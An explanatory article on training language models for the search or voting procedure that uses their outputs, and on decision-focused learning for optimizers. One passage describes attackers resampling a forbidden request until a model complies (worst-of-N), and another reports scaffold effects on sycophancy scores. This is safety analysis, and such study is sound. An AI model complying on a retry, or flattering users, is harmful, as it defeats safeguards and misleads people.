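# Training models for the search and selection that will use them

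## What does it mean to train a model for the search that will use it?

Inference-aware training optimizes a machine-learning model for the result of the larger procedure that will use it, rather than for the quality of a single output. It applies to any predictive model whose output feeds a further computation, such as a traffic model whose forecasts a route planner uses. Most recent work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers now commonly spend extra computation when a model answers, for example by having it write several answers and keeping one. But training usually still scores one answer at a time.

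A language model does not hold one fixed answer to a question. It assigns a probability to every text that could follow the prompt, and a reply is a random draw, so the same question can get different replies on different tries. The *base policy* is the trained model seen this way and taken alone: a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$. After a first stage on huge amounts of text, developers adjust this distribution. In supervised fine-tuning they make given example answers more probable. In reinforcement learning the model writes an answer, a function $r$ gives it a score (the reward), and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. For alignment, where the aim is behaviour that people want, the score typically comes from a *reward model*, which developers have trained on human preferences between answers. They usually add a *KL penalty*, a term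 that keeps the new distribution close to the starting one. Leaving that term out, Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026), in *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, write the standard target as the expected reward of a single draw:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

In use, that draw often goes through a *downstream procedure*, which is whatever turns the model's outputs into the final answer or action. In *best-of-N*, the model writes N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In a *majority vote*, or self-consistency, the system returns the most frequent answer. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) classes these as parallel methods and distinguishes them from sequential methods, which lengthen or revise a single line of reasoning; tree search is a hybrid that copies and refines several partial solutions.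 The *selector* is the part of the procedure that picks among candidates. It can be a reward model, a vote, or a *verifier*, which judges whether an answer is correct, for instance by running a program against tests.

How much a procedure gains from extra samples depends heavily on its selector. The upper limit on accuracy is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct (pass@1 is single-attempt accuracy). Best-of-N reaches this limit with a perfect verifier but can fall far short with an imperfect one. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) reports pass@32 and best-of-32 accuracy for Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on the MATH benchmark of competition problems. Before any inference-aware training, the 32 samples contained a correct answer on 60.0% of problems, but best-of-32 returned a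 correct answer on 26.8%.

The software around a model that makes it an agent is its *scaffold*, which many papers call a "harness". *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes it as a workflow that calls a fixed model repeatedly, keeps state between calls and uses earlier answers to choose later queries. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) lists its usual contents as prompts, tools, memory mechanisms and control logic. In Anthropic's documentation, cited in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. Some authors use "scaffold" only for the parts that developers assemble beforehand and "harness" for the software that runs them, though *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out that the two overlap in practice.

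The scaffold around a model can greatly affect how many tasks it solves. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects results in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solves between 33.6% and 53.6% of the tasks on one coding benchmark, depending on the scaffold. The range for the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 is narrower, from 73.2% to 77.6%.

### Two models and several procedures

Suppose two models attempt a large set of problems. Model A always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while Model B solves each problem one time in five. With a single attempt per problem, A solves 50% and B solves 20%, so ordinary training would favour A.

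If the models can retry and a verifier recognises correct answers, A gains nothing, because it fails the same problems every time. B overtakes A at the fourth attempt. The probability that B misses a problem ten times in a row is $0.8^{10}$, about 11%, so it solves about 89% of the problems within ten attempts.

| Procedure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 50% | 20% |
| Three checked attempts | 50% | 49% |
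| Four checked attempts | 50% | 59% |
| Ten checked attempts | 50% | 89% |
| Large majority vote, wrong answers scattered | 50% | close to 100% |
| Large majority vote, one wrong answer more common than the right one | 50% | close to 0% |

The 89% belongs to B and the verifier jointly. A selector that chose blindly among B's ten answers would bring it back to 20%.

Voting needs no verifier, but it requires the right answer to be more common than any single wrong one. If no wrong answer comes up more than 5% of the time, B's 20% accuracy per attempt is enough for a large vote to be almost always right. If each problem instead has one wrong answer that comes up 30% of the time, a large vote returns that wrong answer. B's accuracy per attempt is the same in both cases, so a training target that measures only that accuracy can't distinguish them.

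Voting over many samples can make a correct answer less likely than drawing a single sample. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew at least 64 samples from each of two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Overall accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a minority of questions gained a lot. These are weak models on hard questions, so the rates should not carry over to current frontier systems, but the mechanism is general.

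Whether errors scatter also depends on how the model arrives at an answer. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched the step-by-step reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off without changing the weights, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. The rate was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the 8B model on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, it rose from 38% to 51%. More matching errors should hurt voting, but reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right shrank by a factor of 2.7, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

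We therefore can't say which model or training target is best until we specify the procedure. Real training can move a model some way from A towards B. In *Compute Aligned Training*, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) fine-tuned the open model Mistral-7B on MATH with a loss designed for 64 attempts. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised pass@64 from 59.8% to 67.6% and lowered pass@1 from 15.8% to 13.5%. The standard errors were around 2 points for pass@64 and 1.5 for pass@1, so the evidence for the gain is stronger than the evidence for the drop.

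### Putting the procedure into the training target

One piece of notation covers all of these cases. Treat the downstream procedure as an operator $T$ that takes in the base policy and gives back another distribution, $T(\pi)$, over the *final* answers. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, use this formulation, as do Ousherovitch and Tewari. Inference-aware training then optimizes the reward of what comes out of $T$:

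$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim T(\pi)(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

If $T$ does nothing, this reduces to the ordinary target. For N attempts with a perfect verifier, $T$ turns a success probability $p$ into $1-(1-p)^N$, which is how B's 0.2 became 0.89. The selector's score is part of $T$, while the reward $r$ is applied separately to the final answer, and the two can disagree. Chow and colleagues keep them separate because a verifier is usually a model that predicts the true reward with some error.

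There are three broad ways to optimize such a target, and they differ mainly in how much one has to know about $T$.

Differentiating through *T* requires a formula for it. Picking the top-scored text out of ten is a discrete step with no slope, but the *probability* that the pick is correct often changes smoothly with the model's probabilities, and training can follow that slope. In effect, each training example is weighted by how much the final result would improve if the model became slightly more likely to answer it correctly. Ousherovitch and Tewari give two cases where ordinary training spends effort on gains that barely affect the final result. Raising a model's success rate on a problem from 50% to 90% hardly changes pass@100, because at least one of the 100 attempts was already almost certain to succeed. In a vote, a right answer with probability 0.35 already beats rivals at 0.1,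 yet standard training keeps pushing its probability towards 1. They had to approximate the formula for votes, since the outcome also depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. The formula may not be simple for multi-step search, and they concede that it may be impossible to derive for agents.

Estimating the effect by sampling does not require the formula. *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) draws k answers during training, computes the result for the whole group, and credits each answer with the group's result minus the result without that answer. This works for any rule that scores a set of answers, but the training signal is sparse and noisy. Under pass@k with right-or-wrong scoring, an answer gets credit only if it is the sole correct one in its group, so problems that are very easy or very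 hard contribute little.

A developer may also want best-of-N with a large N at deployment but have only enough compute to sample a few answers per prompt in training, which must cover many prompts. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *What should post-training optimize?*, point out that ordinary training improves the mean of the reward distribution, whereas best-of-N depends on its upper tail. They estimate the tail from a small sample by assuming that the tail follows a normal curve.

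*Changing the reward* leaves the training algorithm as it was. Balashankar and colleagues measure success by *win rate*, how often one model's answer scores above another's on the same prompt, comparing the answers after the search or selection procedure has run. They prove that for any such procedure, some transformation of the reward makes ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty produce the best policy for it. The right transformation depends on the procedure, the reward model and the starting model, and in general also on the policy being sought. In practice, they convert each score into a rank among the starting model's own answers and then apply a curve chosen for the procedure.

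### The trained model and the deployed system

In alignment, the mismatch affects more than accuracy, because preference training adjusts the model's weights while people interact with the whole system. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write deployed behaviour as $B = f(M, S, C)$, a function of the model, the scaffolding and the context of use. They imagine two clinical assistants that testing the model alone cannot distinguish, because their weights are identical. When a user asks about a drug interaction, one assistant passes the question to the model and returns the first response. The other has a scaffold that makes the model ask for the patient's history, current medications and allergies before it recommends anything.

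The evidence is mixed on how much scaffolds change safety in practice. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports 60,112 evaluations of six models on four safety benchmarks, run both directly and through three scaffolds. Two of the scaffolds changed the pooled safety score by less than a point. A map-reduce scaffold, which splits a task among separate calls and merges the results, lowered it by 7.3 points. Part of that drop may be a measurement artefact, because the splitting step removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions. Scaffold type explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark.

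Those averages combine large changes in opposite directions. On the same test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, found that the choice of harness affects the safety of stronger models more than that of weaker ones, and that the same task can end in harm under one harness but not under another.

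An attacker who resubmits a forbidden request until the model complies is also, in effect, selecting from many answers, in this case the worst one. Balashankar and colleagues model this as *worst-of-N*, the lowest-scored of N samples. A model that gives a harmful reply one time in a hundred looks fairly safe when judged on single answers, but the chance of at least one harmful reply in a hundred independent tries is 63%.

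None of this settles whether training should anticipate the procedure. Tang and colleagues describe a trade-off in which ignoring the procedure during training avoids premature specialization but may lose some of the benefit the procedure could have provided. The choice depends partly on whether anticipating the procedure helps enough to justify the extra complexity. It also depends on how much worse the model does if the guess is wrong, such as when a model tuned for 64 checked attempts gets only one, or when its verifier turns out to be unreliable. Researchers faced both questions well before language models, in work on forecasts that feed an optimizer, called decision-focused learning.

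## How is a predictor trained through the optimizer that uses it?

Decision-focused learning trains a predictor on the quality of the decisions that an optimizer makes from its predictions. In delivery routing, a typical use, the predictor estimates the travel time on every road from *features* such as the weather and the time of day. The optimizer then finds the quickest route based on those estimates, but how long the van takes to drive it depends on the real travel times. The predictor corresponds to the base policy, and the optimizer corresponds to the downstream procedure.

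The standard approach is two-stage training. A developer first fits the model for accuracy, usually by minimizing the squared difference between predicted and real costs, then connects it to the solver. This works well if the model can get close to perfect, since perfect predictions would give perfect decisions. But real models make errors, and only some of those errors change the route.

### Two routes

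Suppose a van can take one of two routes, which actually take 1 hour and 1.5 hours. One model predicts 1.4 and 1.2. Its squared error is $0.4^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.25$, but the solver picks the second route and the van loses half an hour. Another model predicts 3 and 4. Its squared error is 10.25, about forty times as large, but the solver picks the faster route.

The half hour is the *regret*, the extra cost of the decision taken compared with the best one available. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, proposed it as the training loss. Let $c$ be the vector of true costs, $\hat c$ the predicted costs, $S$ the set of allowed decisions and $w^*(\hat c)$ the decision in $S$ that the solver returns for $\hat c$. Their *SPO loss* is

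$$\ell_{\text{SPO}}(\hat c, c) = c^\top w^*(\hat c) - c^\top w^*(c).$$

The first term is the real cost of the decision based on the prediction, and the second is the lowest possible cost. For the two predictions above, the losses are 0.5 and 0.

On a single trip, prediction error and regret don't conflict, because predicting exactly (1, 1.5) brings both to zero. They conflict when one model has to cover many trips and can't fit them all. The tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) gives an example in which one route always costs 1 and the cost of the other depends on a single feature $x$ between 0 and 8. The planner should switch routes at about $x = 1$. A least-squares line puts the switch at $x = 4$, so it picks the wrong route for every trip with $x$ between 1 and 4. Another line fits the data much worse but puts the switch in the right place and gives near-optimal decisions.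 Data from trips with $x$ above 4 mostly improve the fit rather than the decisions, since the best route there is already clear.

Elmachtoub and Grigas give a similar example with 20 data points, in which a separate line predicts each route's cost. The lines that minimize regret fit the data poorly, but the route with the lower predicted cost is the correct one at every data point. The same is true of any two lines that cross between $x = 0.8$ and $0.9$, with the correct route cheaper on each side.

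### A loss with no slope

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. When the loss is regret, the gradient is usually zero. For example, if the first model's prediction moves from (1.4, 1.2) to (1.39, 1.2), the solver still picks the second route and the regret stays at 0.5. The gradient remains zero until the two predicted costs are equal, where the regret jumps from 0.5 to 0 and has no derivative.

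Larger problems behave the same way. When costs and constraints are linear, some corner of the allowed region is always optimal, and there are finitely many corners. The decision therefore stays constant over whole regions of predictions and jumps at their borders. In the chain rule, the gradient of the regret is a product of three factors:

$$\frac{d\,\text{regret}}{d\,\text{weights}} = \frac{d\,\text{regret}}{d\,w^*}\cdot\frac{d\,w^*}{d\,\hat c}\cdot\frac{d\,\hat c}{d\,\text{weights}}$$

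The middle factor is zero almost everywhere, so the product of the three is too. Minimizing regret without gradients is also hard. Elmachtoub and Grigas show that it includes, as a special case, sorting items into two classes with as few errors as possible, which is already computationally hard for many types of model.

Regret also needs a rule for ties. A model that predicts zero for every cost makes all routes tie, so it would score perfectly if the loss used the tied route with the lowest true cost. Elmachtoub and Grigas prevent this by using the tied decision with the highest true cost.

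### SPO+, a convex substitute

Elmachtoub and Grigas replace the regret with a loss that is never below it and that does have a slope. They start from the real cost of the decision $w$ that the solver picks, and add and subtract twice its predicted cost, $2\hat c^\top w$. That changes nothing. Then they loosen the expression in two places. They let $w$ range over all allowed decisions, where before it had to be optimal for $\hat c$. They also replace the lowest predicted cost with the predicted cost of the decision that is truly best, which can't be lower. The result is the *SPO+ loss*:

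$$\ell_{\text{SPO+}}(\hat c, c) = \max_{w \in S}\{c^\top w - 2\hat c^\top w\} + 2\hat c^\top w^*(c) - c^\top w^*(c)$$

This function is convex in the prediction, so descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global. For the prediction (1.4, 1.2), the expression in braces is $1 - 2.8 = -1.8$ for the first route and $1.5 - 2.4 = -0.9$ for the second, so the maximum is $-0.9$. Adding $2 \times 1.4$ and subtracting 1 gives a loss of 0.9. For the prediction (3, 4), the values in braces are $-5$ and $-6.5$, so the maximum is $-5$ and the loss is $-5 + 6 - 1 = 0$.

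| Prediction | Squared error | Route picked | Regret | SPO+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.4, 1.2) | 0.25 | second (wrong) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| (3, 4) | 10.25 | first (right) | 0 | 0 |

With these two routes the formula simplifies to $\max(0,\; 0.5 - 2g)$, where $g = \hat c_2 - \hat c_1$ is how much lower the first route's predicted cost is. The loss reaches zero when $g$ is 0.25, half the true gap, so a prediction that only just picks the right route still incurs a small loss. Support vector machines, a classic method for sorting items into two classes, use the same kind of margin, and in the two-class case SPO+ is exactly their loss.

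A training step uses the slope $2\,(w^*(c) - w^*(2\hat c - c))$. The developer can compute the best decision $w^*(c)$ once and store it, which leaves one solver call per example, on the costs $2\hat c - c$. For (1.4, 1.2) those costs are (1.8, 0.9). The solver returns the second route and the slope is $(2, -2)$. A downhill step of size 0.1 moves the prediction to (1.2, 1.4), which already picks the right route, and a second step moves it to (1.0, 1.6), where the loss is zero. For (3, 4) the solver returns the first route, the two terms cancel, and training leaves the prediction alone, however wrong it is. (Real training moves the model's weights, so a correction for one trip also shifts the predictions for others.)

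Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the model, minimizing SPO+ also minimizes expected regret. The proof assumes that the costs have a continuous distribution symmetric about its mean, and that the mean costs have a single best decision. Least squares has the same guarantee, so the theorem shows that SPO+ is a sound loss, but experiments are needed to tell whether it is a better one. Heyuan Liu and Grigas (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, later proved a quantitative version, in which a nearly minimal SPO+ loss implies nearly minimal regret.

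In the original experiments, on shortest paths and investment portfolios, the advantage of SPO+ generally grew as the model became more misspecified. When the true relationship was highly nonlinear, a linear model trained with SPO+ beat random forests, which are much more flexible. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) also uses SPO+ because regret is too hard to minimize directly.

### Giving the optimizer a slope

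SPO+ needs the true costs in the training data, and it applies only when the optimizer is the last step. A second family of methods keeps the original loss but alters the optimizer so that its decision changes smoothly with the prediction. Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023) describe the main versions in a survey also titled *Decision-Focused Learning*.

*Differentiable optimization layers* treat the solver as a layer of the neural network. Amos and Kolter built the first widely used one, OptNet, in 2017, for problems with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. An optimal decision satisfies a set of equations called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. Differentiating these equations gives a linear system whose solution is the rate at which the optimal decision changes with each predicted number. Each training step therefore solves the optimization problem once and then the linear system.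 In the same year, Donti, Amos and Kolter extended the idea to other convex problems by approximating them with quadratic ones. Their models predict a probability distribution, such as the mean and variance of electricity demand, and the optimizer uses that distribution to choose a decision.

These layers don't help with an unmodified linear program, because its solution jumps. In 2019 Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe added a quadratic penalty, $\mu\lVert w\rVert^2$, to the optimizer's objective during training and removed it afterwards. The penalty favors mixing decisions. In the two-route problem, the optimizer sends a share $\tfrac12 + g/(4\mu)$ of the traffic down the first route, cut off at 0 and 1. With $\mu = 1$, the prediction (1.4, 1.2) gives a share of 45%, which rises as $g$ rises, so training has a slope to follow. With $\mu = 0.05$, the share is 0 and so is the slope. A large $\mu$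 makes training optimize decisions that the real solver would never make. With $\mu = 1$, the prediction (3, 4) sends only 75% of the traffic down the first route, so training keeps adjusting the predictor on a trip that the real solver already gets right.

*Perturbed optimizers* (Berthet and colleagues, 2020) smooth the decision by adding random noise to the predicted costs, solving $M$ noisy copies of the problem and averaging the results. If the noise on each cost is normal with standard deviation 1, the solver picks the first route in about 44% of copies when the predicted costs are (1.4, 1.2), and that share changes gradually with the prediction. The same copies yield an estimate of the slope, so a training step takes $M$ solver calls. The method works with any solver because it doesn't need to differentiate it. Less noise brings the average closer to the decision without noise but makes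 the slope estimates more erratic. Language-model training gets the same smoothing without added noise, because sampling is already random.

Pogančić and colleagues (2020) use two solver calls instead of noise. The first call uses the predicted costs $\hat c$. For regret, the second uses $\hat c + \delta c$, which adds $\delta$ times the true costs to the prediction. In the example, the first call returns the second route. With $\delta = 1$, the second call gets (2.4, 2.7) and returns the first route. The difference between the two decisions serves as the slope, and a step along it lowers the first predicted cost and raises the second. If $\delta$ is below 0.4 in this example, both calls return the same route and the predictions don't change, so developers have to tune $\delta$.

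### Training on a stand-in for regret

All of these methods run a solver for every example in every epoch (a pass through the training data). With 1,000 examples and 100 epochs, SPO+ makes 100,000 solver calls. These calls take little compute for short routes but a lot for hard scheduling problems.

With *learned losses*, all the solver calls happen before the predictor is trained. For each training example, Shah and colleagues (2022) sample possible predictions near the true values, run the solver on each and record the regret. They then fit a simple convex function to those results and train the predictor on the fitted functions, without the solver. Taking $S$ samples per example requires $S$ solver calls per example, made only once. A fitted function may be inaccurate for predictions unlike the sampled ones. A later version needs fewer samples because it shares information between examples.

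Mulamba and colleagues (2021) store solutions during training and treat the best stored solution as the true optimum. In their experiments, running the real solver for 5% of predictions was often enough. The stored solutions also allow new kinds of loss. One trains the model to give the truly best decision a better predicted objective value than the stored alternatives, and others train it to rank the stored decisions correctly.

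### Benchmark results

Mandi and colleagues compared two-stage training with ten decision-focused methods. They tuned every method on separate validation data and ran each final test ten times with different random starting weights. Six of their seven tasks include a two-stage baseline.

The most informative task varies how misspecified the model is. The problem is to cross a 5×5 grid with 40 road segments, using a linear model that predicts each segment's cost from five features. The true costs are a power of a linear function of the features, multiplied by random noise of up to 50% in either direction. Each method was trained on 1,000 examples and tested on 10,000. With a power of 1, the linear model is well-specified, and two-stage training had the lowest regret. SPO+ was slightly worse and the other methods were considerably worse. With a power of 2, two-stage training and SPO+ tied for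 the lowest regret. At powers of 4 and above, a decision-focused method had the lowest regret, and at a power of 8, nine of the ten decision-focused methods beat two-stage training.

Decision-focused training showed its clearest advantage on maps from the video game *Warcraft II*. A neural network looks at an image of the terrain and predicts how hard each square is to cross, and the solver finds the easiest path from corner to corner. Every decision-focused method that Mandi and colleagues could run had much lower regret than two-stage training, and the gap widened as the maps grew from 12×12 to 30×30 squares. Their explanation is that, with the same error per square, a bigger map offers more chances for an error to change the path. They could not run the quadratic-penalty method because combining its solver with a large neural network took too much computing power.

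Results were much closer for investment portfolios, where the optimizer maximizes the return subject to a limit on risk. Two-stage training did very well, and SPO+ was slightly better except in the linear setting. The perturbation methods and the quadratic penalty did worse than two-stage training, possibly because they were designed for linear constraints and the risk limit is quadratic.

Two other tasks used electricity prices from Ireland. In one, the optimizer schedules jobs on machines to minimize the energy bill. SPO+ and the perturbation methods beat two-stage training, but the quadratic penalty did poorly. It has to allow fractional jobs during training, and the best fractional schedule may differ a lot from the best one that keeps jobs whole. In the other task, a *knapsack problem*, the optimizer picks the most valuable half-hour slots within a budget. Allowing fractions changes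 the solution very little in this task, and the quadratic penalty had the lowest regret at the smallest budget.

On the sixth task, matching scientific articles that cite each other, every method's average regret was above 80% of the optimal value. Most decision-focused methods clearly improved on two-stage training in only one of the task's three versions.

No method was best on every task, but SPO+ was the most consistent, so it seems a sensible first choice when the true costs are available. However, on the scheduling task, SPO+ and the perturbation methods took almost 100 times as long per epoch as two-stage training. The methods that store solutions fell in between.

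The survey also mentions a delivery-routing project in which decision-focused training brought no advantage, which the researchers blamed on having fewer than 200 training examples. This is plausible because regret discards much of the information in each example. A trip on which the solver already picks the right route contributes nothing, even if the predicted times are far off.

### Prices in place of solver calls

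Rodriguez-Diaz, Bansak and Paulson (2025), in *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning*, cut the number of solver calls for problems in which the optimizer picks one option from each of several groups, subject to shared limits. In one of their test tasks, modelled on refugee resettlement, each person goes to one location, each location has a fixed number of places, and a model predicts how well each person would do in each location.

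Solving such a problem once also gives a shadow price, or *dual variable*, for each shared limit. A place in a crowded location has a high shadow price. Training can then treat each person separately, because the best option for a person is roughly the one with the highest predicted outcome minus its shadow price. Suppose the model predicts 0.8 for a person in the first location and 0.7 in the second, and the shadow prices are 0.2 and 0.05. The net scores are 0.6 and 0.65, so this person goes to the second location.

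Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues train the predictor by turning the net scores into probabilities, with higher scores getting higher probabilities. Their *Dual-Guided Loss* is low when options with good true outcomes are probable. The loss has an ordinary gradient, so training can continue for many steps without a solver. The dual variables become outdated as the predictions change, so the solver runs again every $U$ epochs to update them. In practice, the researchers also subtract the dual variables from the true outcomes and add a squared-error term, because the basic loss was hard to minimize when places were scarce.

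| Method | Work per training example | Solver calls per example and epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage training | compare predicted and true costs | none |
| SPO+ | solve for $2\hat c - c$, compare with the best decision | 1 |
| Quadratic penalty | solve the smoothed problem, then differentiate it | 1, plus a linear system |
| Perturbed optimizer | solve noisy copies and average | $M$ |
| Learned loss | evaluate the fitted function | none, after $S$ calls at the start |
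| Stored solutions | search the stored decisions | about 0.05 |
| Dual-Guided Loss | subtract prices, compute probabilities | $1/U$ |

The method reached low regret far sooner than SPO+ or the quadratic penalty on synthetic matching problems with 10 or 50 people and three locations, and on the Irish knapsack task with 24 or 48 items. On the larger version of each task, the quadratic penalty eventually reached slightly lower regret, but it took roughly 100 times as much training time. Even a variant that computes the prices only once, from the true outcomes, got good results quickly.

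The comparison shows a gain over methods that call the solver at every step, but it leaves out learned losses and stored solutions, the closest competitors on compute. The theory also covers a narrower range of problems than the experiments. Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues prove that regret shrinks to zero as their loss approaches its minimum, but the proof assumes that allowing fractional choices never changes the best decision. This assumption typically holds for matching and shortest paths but generally fails for knapsack problems.

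### What happens to the predictions

Decision-focused training can leave a model with predictions that are useless for anything but the decision. The SPO loss doesn't change when every predicted cost is multiplied by ten, so a model trained with it may predict 3 hours for a 1-hour route. A delivery company couldn't use that prediction to tell customers when a van will arrive. *DFF* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared predictions for a shortest-path problem. Two-stage training kept their distribution close to that of the real costs, while SPO+ and two other decision-focused losses shifted it a long way.

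Their remedy keeps the accurate model and trains a small correction on top of it. A second network multiplies each prediction by a factor between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and only this network is trained on the decision loss. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, it can turn (1.4, 1.2) into (1.26, 1.32), which is enough to pick the right route, but it cannot reach (3, 4). The limit has a similar purpose to the KL penalty in language-model training. The original model can be anything that produces numbers, including a decision tree or a traffic simulator, because training doesn't need to differentiate it.

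Yang and colleagues report that the corrected models led to better decisions than the uncorrected ones on network-flow problems, portfolio problems and two ride-hailing tasks that allocate subsidies. However, the limit on the size of corrections means that some mistakes can't be fixed. If the accurate model had predicted 2 for the first route and 1.2 for the second, no 10% correction would bring the first prediction below the second. A wider limit would allow that correction, but it would also tie the predictions more closely to one optimizer, which matters if that optimizer later changes.

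## When does training for the decision beat training for accuracy?

Training for the decision beats training for accuracy mainly when the model class is *misspecified*, meaning it does not contain the true relationship between features and costs, and there is enough data for that flaw to matter more than noise. When the class is *well-specified*, meaning it does contain the true relationship, two-stage training usually reaches low regret with fewer examples.

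Most of the theory compares two-stage training with *end-to-end training*, which picks the model whose decisions would have performed best on the training data. Finding that model is usually too hard, so practitioners train with a surrogate loss such as SPO+ instead.

### Regret on new data

A model can have low regret on its training examples and high regret on new ones. El Balghiti, Elmachtoub and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization Bounds in the Predict-then-Optimize Framework*, put a limit on the difference. They assume independent examples from a single distribution, a linear objective and a known, bounded set of allowed decisions. The model class may be misspecified. For linear models that predict $d$ costs from $p$ features, and a feasible region with $K$ corners, the bound is

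$$R(f) \;\le\; \hat R(f) + 2\omega\sqrt{\frac{2dp\,\log(nK^2)}{n}} + \omega\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $R(f)$ is the expected regret of model $f$ on new data, $\hat R(f)$ is its average regret on the $n$ training examples, and $\omega$ is the largest regret possible. The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for all linear models at once. The number of corners often grows exponentially with $d$, but only its logarithm appears in the bound.

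Even so, the bound is very loose. The shortest-path benchmark of Mandi and colleagues had 40 road segments, five features and 1,000 training examples, and 70 direct routes cross its grid. With those numbers, the bound allows regret on new data to exceed training regret by about $5\omega$, but regret never exceeds $\omega$ anyway. The bound would only rule anything out with about 30,000 examples, yet SPO+ did well on that benchmark with 1,000.

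We also can't use the bound to tell which kind of training is better, since it covers every linear model, including one trained for accuracy. El Balghiti and colleagues prove tighter bounds for feasible regions with curved boundaries, where the best decision shifts gradually as the costs change. If the model's weights are also limited in size, these bounds need not depend on the number of features.

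Liu and Grigas work out how low the SPO+ loss has to be to guarantee low regret. In a region with corners, getting within $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible regret can require getting within about $\epsilon^2$ of the lowest possible SPO+ loss. The sampling error in the SPO+ loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so their bound on the excess regret shrinks like $1/n^{1/4}$, and halving it takes 16 times as much data. For certain curved regions, getting within about $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible SPO+ loss is enough, so the bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ and halving it takes four times as much data.

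These results require a well-specified model class and costs that are reasonably spread out. If the costs fall into two tight clusters, a prediction can have almost the lowest possible SPO+ loss and still lead to the wrong decision. The rates are upper bounds, so SPO+ may learn faster than $1/n^{1/4}$, a question Liu and Grigas leave open for feasible regions with corners.

### Near-ties and the speed of learning

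*Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) shows that two-stage training can learn good decisions much faster than end-to-end training when the model class is well-specified, even though end-to-end training optimizes the decisions directly. Without further assumptions about the problem, the paper's bounds for both methods shrink like $1/\sqrt n$ in the number of training examples $n$, ignoring logarithmic factors. That rate allows for the worst case, in which the best two decisions are almost tied for a large share of inputs and a tiny prediction error can change which one is chosen for many of those inputs.

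Real problems are rarely that bad. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the gap in expected cost between the best decision for input $x$ and the next best corner. Hu and colleagues assume that small gaps are rare:

$$\Pr\big(0 < \Delta(X) \le \delta\big) \;\le\; (\text{constant}\cdot\delta)^{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, halving $\delta$ halves the limit on the share of near-ties. If the best two routes are within 6 minutes of each other on 10% of trips, they might be within 3 minutes on 5%. The value $\alpha = 1$ is typical when expected costs are linear in the features and the features have a bounded density. A larger $\alpha$ means fewer near-ties, and $\alpha = 0$ sets no limit.

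| Near-ties | End-to-end regret | Two-stage regret |
|---|---|---|
| Any number ($\alpha = 0$) | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| Proportional to the gap ($\alpha = 1$) | $n^{-2/3}$ | $n^{-1}$ |
| Proportional to the squared gap ($\alpha = 2$) | $n^{-3/4}$ | $n^{-3/2}$ |

The end-to-end rates also require that exact ties almost never happen. The two-stage rates require that a model with low average error has low error at nearly every input, which generally holds for linear models and decision trees. Hu and colleagues prove that the end-to-end rates are the best possible for a method that assumes only that the class contains the best *decision rule*. Two-stage training can beat these rates because it also assumes that the class contains the true costs.

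*The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization* (Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith, 2026) gives a simple explanation for the $1/n$ rate. A prediction error of size $\epsilon$ changes the decision only if the best two decisions are within about $\epsilon$ of a tie. That happens for a share of inputs proportional to $\epsilon$, and each wrong decision adds regret of about $\epsilon$, so average regret is proportional to $\epsilon^2$. In a well-specified parametric model, the prediction error is typically about $1/\sqrt n$, which gives regret of about $1/n$. In the paper's simulations on a triangle, a pentagon and a cube, regret grew as the error raised to a power between 1.98 and 2.02.

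### A one-dimensional example

Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a problem that has a single feature $x$, spread evenly between −1 and 1. The goal is to choose a decision $z$, also between −1 and 1, that minimizes the expected value of $Yz$. $Y$ equals $x$ plus normal noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, so the best decision is $z = 1$ when $x$ is negative and $z = -1$ when $x$ is positive.

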